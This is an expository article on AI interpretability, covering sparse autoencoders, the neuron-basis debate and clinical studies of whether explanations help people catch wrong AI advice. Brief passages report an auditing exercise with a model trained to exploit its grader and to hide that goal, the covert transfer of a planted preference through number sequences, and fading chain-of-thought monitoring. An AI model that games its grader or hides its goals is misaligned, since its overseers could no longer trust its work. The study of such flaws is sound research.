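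Tracing is most useful when a few bad examples, such as a batch of records with the wrong outcome, have a large effect. It works less well when the same error occurs many times. If 40 websites copied a withdrawn guideline, removing one copy would hardly change the output, so each copy would look unimportant. An analyst would have to find the copies and estimate their combined effect.

The cause of an error is even harder to find when none of the training examples are wrong. If the hospital tool gives a low score to a patient nobody has worried about yet, because no one ordered a blood test at 3 a.m., tracing the score will lead to thousands of accurate records of past patients. The analyst would have to notice what those records have in common and know why doctors order blood tests in the middle of the night.

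## Examining the computation inside a model

An analyst who has a model's parameters can also record its internal activity as it processes a case and try to work out what that activity represents, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. This might reveal an influence that nobody thought to test for, such as the 3 a.m. blood tests. Recording the activity is easy because each neuron is one of the network's weighted sums and outputs a number, but it is much harder to work out what that number means.

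### Why one neuron may not stand for one concept

One way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that produce its highest values and look for what they have in common. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the wrong unit for this, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1, an image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

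The leading explanation was superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern of activity across several neurons for each concept and letting the patterns overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that together represent five concepts.

Suppose two neurons in the hospital tool have to represent five conditions, and each condition gets its own direction in a plane, 72 degrees from the next. Diabetes sets the neurons to (1, 0), kidney failure to (0.31, 0.95), infection to (−0.81, 0.59), and so on. The first neuron reacts to all five conditions. To test for one of them, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that condition's pair and adds the two results. For a patient with only diabetes, this gives 1 for diabetes, 0.31 for the two neighbouring conditions and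 −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 detects only diabetes.

This fails when certain conditions occur together. A patient with diabetes and infection produces (0.19, 0.59). The test then gives 0.62 for kidney failure, which the patient doesn't have, and only 0.19 each for diabetes and infection. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Real networks also have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

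### Sparse autoencoders and the names of features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping patterns. It converts a layer's activity, *h*, into a much longer list, *f*, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

*f* = max(0, *Wₑh* + *bₑ*)

*ĥ* = *W*′*f* + *b*′

Training adjusts the weights *Wₑ* and *W*′ and the constants to minimise

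‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ*fᵢ*

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, the second penalises large or numerous entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry is called a feature. In the example, the autoencoder might learn one feature per condition and describe most patients with a single nonzero entry.

The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to a wrong description. For the patient with diabetes and infection, the diabetes and infection features at 1 each reproduce the two neurons' activity exactly, but so does the kidney failure feature alone at 0.62. The penalty is lower for 0.62 than for a total of 2, so the autoencoder would activate the kidney failure feature instead. Such coincidences should be much rarer with thousands of neurons.

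The autoencoder identifies its features only by number. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, a language model labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely. One feature was most active on "extra", followed by "mile", and the tokens it made more likely included "extra" and "spur". The language model generated the option of adding something about service before it listed "extra mile" first.

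Such a label summarises the strongest examples and may be wrong about the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection. Different teams also got different features from the same model.

Features with similar labels can have different effects. In an example from Anthropic, three features that all seemed related to blue were active on a question about the colour of a sapphire. Its researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features, and in each group only one feature changed the answer when reversed. Common measures of an autoencoder's quality don't establish what its features do either, since autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can get similar scores.

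### Tracing an answer from feature to feature

An attribution graph shows which features led to a particular output. Software builds one by replacing the network's neurons with features that do roughly the same calculation, then running one prompt. It calculates how much each active feature added to each later one and drops the weak connections so that a person can read the graph.

Take a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for capitals to favour "Austin". If the total input to the "Austin" feature is 5.0, the graph might attribute 2.4 to Texas, 1.6 to capitals and 0.4 directly to Dallas. The remaining 0.6 would come from activity that the features failed to reproduce, which the graph can only label as error. (These numbers are invented.)

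Graphs of this kind have surprised the people who made them. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that Anthropic's researchers had Claude complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They expected Claude to pick a rhyme only at the end of the second line, but it already represented "rabbit" before starting that line.

A graph is only a hypothesis about causes. Researchers test it with a causal intervention, in which they change a feature inside the original model and run the prompt again. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* shows that adding a feature for California on the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". The prompt never mentions California, so this is good evidence that the model looks up the capital of whichever state it represents internally.

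Interventions can also mislead. In an experiment reported in *It's not you, it's your AI*, Park and colleagues found a single neuron in each of several open models that could switch an investment recommendation without any change to the prompt. That neuron can control the advice, but it may have little influence at its normal values. An analyst could test this by setting the neuron to its average value and checking whether the ordinary recommendation changes. Switching off a feature, like removing one of several guidelines, may leave the recommendation unchanged even if the feature contributed to it, because another feature may do the same job.

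Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* adds that understanding a graph took people a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. The typical emergency patient's notes in Wisconsin were roughly a thousand times longer than those prompts.

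### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped establish the older view of neurons, but he rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it.

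Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job.

In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything* points out that the jump to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a more useful one. The 2023 figure was for the model GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The network hasn't changed, so this difference must come from better tools, looser criteria or both. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability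 at Google DeepMind, thinks the criteria are too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Loose themes are a concern because people can think of a common theme for almost any collection of things. A theme is more convincing if it also predicts the neuron's behaviour on new inputs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test sounds fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to a theme such as Colorado.

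In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. The researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, instead examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the John of the New Testament Gospel. It contributed "John" to the output in both cases, although its inputs alone make it look like an arbitrary mixture.

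These results measure different things:

| Work | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata's 2023 project | Neurons judged interpretable, by its most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases in which a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |
| Tigges and colleagues | Rise in prediction error after removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity | 2.9% |

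Shone and Dunlap's result means that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

Neurons may be no worse than autoencoder features for tracing a model's computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a similarly small number of neurons can account for a computation. It also introduced a method for tracing answers directly through neurons, without relying on an autoencoder's reconstruction.

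However, a comparatively small set of neurons can still be too large to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models each had to keep per token if prediction error could rise by only 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one second per label, reading the labels for 286,000 neurons would take 79 hours for a single token. According to the post, Tigges and colleagues left out a part of the network that is always active, and counting it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The 2.9% is an average, so the weak activity they removed might still matter for a few unusual patients.

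Even accurate labels for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires in combination with one for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). That figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since a mechanic could name nine out of ten parts of an engine without knowing how it runs.

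### Tests with a known flaw

A more practical test is whether these methods can find a model's faults. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes how Marks and colleagues corrected a classifier that was supposed to predict people's professions but relied on gender. They found features for gender inside it and held them at their average values. A similar repair might work on the hospital tool if an analyst found a feature for blood tests at night. The analyst would still have to realise that the feature was a problem, as Caruana's doctors did with asthma.

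In an auditing exercise, one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it, so their findings can be checked against a known answer. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the hidden goal. A fourth team could only chat with the model and failed. Sparse autoencoders were among the successful teams' tools, but they could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

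Some planted flaws cannot be found by reading the training data. For example, if a model that favours cats writes long sequences of numbers, training a second model on those numbers can make the second model favour cats too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies flaws of this type by comparing each neuron before and after the training that introduced the flaw, and reports that neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method requires a copy of the model from before that training, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have.

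Results on routine tasks have been worse. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity did better than one that used sparse autoencoder features, including on types of request not in its training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In the tests by Shone and Dunlap, neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

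Doing worse than trained classifiers matters less when the goal is to find unsuspected errors. Training a classifier requires examples of the error, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has none.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how models work and now concentrates on safety problems it can help with immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the chain of thought may become less useful for catching misbehaviour.

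### What an Alzheimer's model relied on

Scientific models pose an extra difficulty because people often can't read their inputs. Researchers can name a feature in a language model by reading the sentences that activate it. Goodfire notes about its work with the Mayo Clinic that DNA models are harder to interpret because both their inputs and their internal representations are in the "language" of DNA.

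Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades takes as input fragments of DNA from blood and chemical marks called methyl groups, which affect how genes work. A classifier built on the model predicts whether a person has Alzheimer's disease. The training data for this task came from only 81 people but contained more than 30 billion fragments.

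Goodfire first trained small classifiers to check which properties of a fragment could be recovered from Pleiades's activity. Length and methylation were both easy to recover, but this did not establish which of them the Alzheimer's prediction depended on. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the prediction. Nine features accounted for most of the Alzheimer's classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to the disease.

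They then built a much simpler model to test whether length was useful by itself. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. The results for 25 people from another cohort are below, scored with the same ranking measure as the pneumonia models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

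| Information used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap heavily, so the claim that length works better in new patients is still tentative. The simple model confirms that fragment length carries some information about the disease in these people, but it doesn't explain Pleiades, which might use length differently.

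Goodfire says it can't yet tell whether the study found new knowledge or exposed an error. Shorter fragments could reflect the way cells die in Alzheimer's disease, or some other difference between patients and healthy volunteers, such as how long their blood sat before processing. The second cohort and the researchers' use of rankings within each person instead of raw lengths make the latter less likely. The same simple model was no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that shorter fragments aren't a general sign of brain disease. A biological experiment would be more convincing than any further study of the network.

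### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess makes it easier to test whether people can learn what a model has learned, because the moves are easy to read and programs play far better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

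They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step, and preferred directions that involved few neurons. To avoid elementary concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move.

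The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version found the right moves in new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them too well. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both steps.

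Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on a few of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
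| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then brought it back. The weakness allows a queen sacrifice a few moves later. The grandmaster matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on the concept and two in the four afterwards. Another player solved a puzzle about gaining space while behind in material but got a later one wrong. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably did not learn the concept.

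All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players might have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts. The researchers checked for this with the weaker program, which learned less from random AlphaZero positions, but they had no comparison like this for the grandmasters. The study is still better evidence of new knowledge than the Alzheimer's work, because strong players could follow the ideas and called some new. It was not designed to find mistakes in AlphaZero, and it treated AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers.

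A teacher can reasonably discard concepts that nobody can learn, but an auditor can't, because those concepts may still affect the model's output. A feature can also look meaningless only because the reader lacks the knowledge to recognize it. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali. Decoding the strings and translating the Bengali showed that they were "pr" words too.

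A feature in a medical model may have no such translation. An analyst can switch it off, see which patients' scores change and look for something they share, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a laboratory. If the analyst finds nothing in common, they know that the feature affects the score but not whether it should.

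## Whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations

An accurate explanation may not change what people do with the advice. When the invented hospital tool raises an alert, the nurse can accept or reject it. A useful explanation would lead her to accept more of the right alerts and reject more of the wrong ones. But an explanation might instead lead her to accept more of both, because advice sounds more convincing when it comes with reasons.

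Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and neglect evidence against it. To measure either, an experimenter must use cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them, and report the results for the wrong-advice cases separately.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the help of an image classifier, whose prediction was right for ten of them and wrong for two. Everyone saw the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was either a Grad-CAM heat map,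 a set of similar photographs with the same label, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. (GPT-4V had not made the prediction, so its paragraph was a defence of another system's answer.)

The advice changed people's accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
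| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's paragraph | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that raised overall accuracy most also did the most damage when the classifier was wrong. The last column is an average of the other two, weighted by the ten right predictions and two wrong ones. For the language model's paragraph, this gives

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65

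and for the bare prediction it gives (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 = 4.73. Both match the published totals apart from rounding.

Over 1,000 photographs with the same share of errors, replacing bare predictions with the language model's paragraphs would add about 40 correct answers where the classifier was right and lose about 11 where it was wrong. The net gain of 29 does not by itself show that the paragraphs helped people judge the advice, because the same gain would appear if they merely made people follow it more often, whether or not it was right.

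People can score higher on overall accuracy by accepting every recommendation than by judging each one. With the classifier's help, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. A participant who accepted every prediction without looking at the photographs would have scored 83.3% while catching none of the classifier's errors.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the classifier is wrong. The bare prediction is the better choice here if accepting a wrong prediction is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the effects stayed the same size, the paragraphs would lose their advantage over bare predictions once more than about 42% of predictions were wrong. But the effects would probably change, since people would notice that the advice was often bad.

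Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but unusual mole that the classifier labelled as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a sign doctors look for in melanoma. GPT-4V rarely cited signs that were absent, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A person with no training can check that a mole is lopsided, but not how often lopsided moles are harmless, so the explanation passes the only check they can make.

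### Whether doctors resisted wrong advice

The same team gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on that version, Zewe reports that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, and that they did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. The researchers think doctors check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form an opinion.

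That is plausible, but the figures in the 2025 preprint support it less than they seem to. Without advice, the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. It changed their accuracy by about two percentage points at most, and a group that believed all of the wrong advice might have shown a similar change.

The physicians also often didn't follow the classifier when it was right. It was right for 80% of the photographs of the four main diseases in the test, but the physicians' first choice was right only 33% of the time after they saw its predictions. They must have put its diagnosis first in well under half of the cases where it was right. Many seem to have listed it second or third, because accuracy counting all three entries rose to about 60%.

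Xu and colleagues tried to rule out task difficulty as an explanation by giving the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. They also counted how many people in each group were "deferential", meaning that they never got an answer right when the AI was wrong, and found a higher share among the students. But someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the diseases would also count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest), since less skilled people are more likely to get both of the difficult photographs wrong on their own.

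The claim that physicians did best without an explanation is also tentative. In the preprint, the bare prediction raised their accuracy by 8.1 points more than the language model's paragraph did, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. One clear benefit of the paragraphs was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy much better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). This could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

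### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' experience each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI advice. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer that did little more than name a diagnosis and restate the case; a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a reason; or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

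Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 over the short answer. The list raised it by only 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors. Their own figures on how often the radiologists followed its advice do not support this:

| Format | GPT-4 right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
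|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

(The third column covers cases in which the explanation was right as well as the diagnosis, and the fourth covers cases in which both were wrong.)

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses just as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a short answer. Their accuracy was still 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning, mainly because GPT-4 was right more often when the researchers asked it to reason that way. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists followed at least 90.8% of these correct diagnoses, which amounts to at least 72.6% of all cases. With the short answer, it was right in 75% of cases, and radiologists followed at most 90.1% of the correct diagnoses, or at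 most 67.6% of all cases. At least 5 of the 7.2 points therefore came from cases in which there was no error to catch.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from that of the advice's quality. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. The researchers note that this comparison drops the cases in which the advice made the most difference. Accuracy was also so high that GPT-4 must have been right in most of the remaining cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well people catch errors.

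The 80% for the list is the most worrying number in the study. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, which discourages a radiologist from thinking of a sixth. However, the three groups received different advice as well as different explanations. GPT-4's first choice was wrong for seven patients in the list format, five in the short format and four in the step-by-step format, and the extra errors may have been more tempting. For example, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and further tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step version gave it, but the list left it out and began with a cancer that had spread to the eye from elsewhere.

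### Biased advice and experienced readers

Other experiments avoided this problem by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists graded 40 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of them. The least experienced readers graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did much better when it was wrong, with 46% correct compared with 82% when it was right, but they still misgraded more than half of those mammograms. The suggestions came without explanations, so the study measures the automation bias that an explanation would have to overcome.

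Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI recommendations. According to Michigan Engineering, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. MDedge reports that 226 of them received the AI's ratings with explanations and 231 without. Some ratings came from a standard model and others from a model with a deliberate bias, such as always diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which could have revealed the bias by highlighting parts of the image irrelevant to the disease.

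Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. This 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The trial can't rule out that heat maps help a little, but they clearly did not restore the accuracy that clinicians had without AI. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites the 11.3-point drop as a warning about overreliance.

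This fits the results for planted shortcuts in X-rays, where people seldom noticed the shortcut from heat maps unless they were already looking for it. A doctor who sees a highlighted rib may assume the software has detected something subtle there, especially if she has heard that such systems can detect things people can't.

Explanations may hurt novices more than they help. Teng, Tan and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students early in their training, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026). Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence was also no guide to whether their answers were right, so they could not have relied on it to know when to ask for help.

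### Trust and preference as measures of success

Many studies of explanations don't test whether people catch errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 found an improvement. Only six of the 51 tested safety experimentally, for instance by deliberately including cases where the AI was wrong. Two of these found that explanations improved safety, two found that they reduced it, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

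In one of the two negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberate errors. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer images, and more detailed explanations made their diagnoses less accurate. Both positive studies used explanations designed to make people hesitate. One design presented opposing arguments, as in a court case.

There is even less evidence from actual care. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations in real time during ordinary work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

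*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations in their own professional terms. This extra trust is good only if it goes to correct recommendations. If a system makes mistakes, explanations that increase trust could make it safer or just more persuasive.

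People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same solutions in six formats and inserted a single mistake into some of them. The problems involved arithmetic, logic and looking up facts, and took about four steps. These are the results for four of the formats:

| Format | Chose it as favourite | Found the inserted mistake | Reported a mistake in a correct solution |
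|---|---|---|---|
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding mistakes. Participants most often picked the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors. They did find most of the errors with it, but they also flagged more nonexistent ones than with any other format.

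The ranking is uncertain because each percentage seems to be based on only about 20 solutions. Lim and colleagues also inserted factual mistakes into just two of the formats, the smaller problems and the template, so the errors in those two may have been harder to find. A single wrong step in a short calculation is about the easiest kind of error to find by reading, so 95.5% is close to a best case. The figure for an alert with 2,000 inputs is likely to be much lower.

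### Arguments for and against an answer

Most explanations argue for the recommendation and leave the reader to think of objections. The obvious alternative is to supply the objections too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high-school graduates, who judged whether a language model had correctly answered questions from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering schools. The questions were too hard for most participants to solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25:

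| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments for the answer increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only condition that truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their table doesn't support this, because the summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the changes were smaller. People who saw the full reasoning were as accurate overall as those who saw the two-sided arguments (60.4%),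 but their improvement came entirely from accepting more right answers.

The differences are also small for groups of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop with two-sided arguments amounts to about seven judgments, which chance could easily produce. The positive study of contrasting arguments in the review by Ud Din and colleagues makes the result more credible, but the result still needs to be tested in a much larger trial.

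Two-sided explanations include objections even when the recommendation is correct, which can lead people to reject it. Participants accepted fewer correct answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw the full reasoning or only the supporting arguments. Because wrong answers come with objections too, the presence of objections doesn't help readers tell which answers are right. The format can help only if objections to wrong answers tend to be stronger and readers can recognize the difference.

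Mrs Jones takes ibuprofen, which interacts with her warfarin and raises her risk of internal bleeding. An argument against stopping the ibuprofen might be that her arthritis pain will return. A pharmacist would see at once that the pain matters but is less serious than internal bleeding. Mrs Jones might weigh the two differently because she remembers the pain and has never had a bleed.

Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They rated arguments for the answer helpful 83% of the time, more than any other format, and the model's full reasoning only 56.5% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, right or wrong, and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning sign, since most of the answers that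 came with it were wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to limit overreliance is to have people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Someone who has already written "harmless" has to notice when the software's answer differs and decide which is wrong. Zewe reports that the dermatology researchers favour this approach, with the AI then suggesting other conditions to consider.

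Xu and colleagues assigned about half of their participants to decide first and half to see the AI's advice first. People in the second group later reconsidered their answers with the advice hidden. The order did not significantly affect overall accuracy for laypeople or physicians. The share of deferential laypeople was an average of 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the advice first, but this difference was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians, 19 points, was in the group that received the language model's explanations. This suggests that the resistance Xu and colleagues found in physicians may depend partly on physicians deciding for themselves first.

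Spitzer and colleagues cite contrasting research on diagnostic software, in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but had little effect once doctors had formed a hypothesis. These findings are compatible because advice has less influence on people who have already decided. Deciding first should therefore reduce both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice. This approach is most attractive when people are good at the task and the software makes mistakes they would not make.

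Deciding first also gives researchers better data. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which people classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. One group answered before receiving the AI's recommendation and could then revise, while another group answered only after receiving it. When someone in the first group ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI, researchers can use that person's first answer to tell whether the AI misled them or they would have been wrong anyway. A hospital that recorded nurses' first judgments could make the same comparison for its own alerts.

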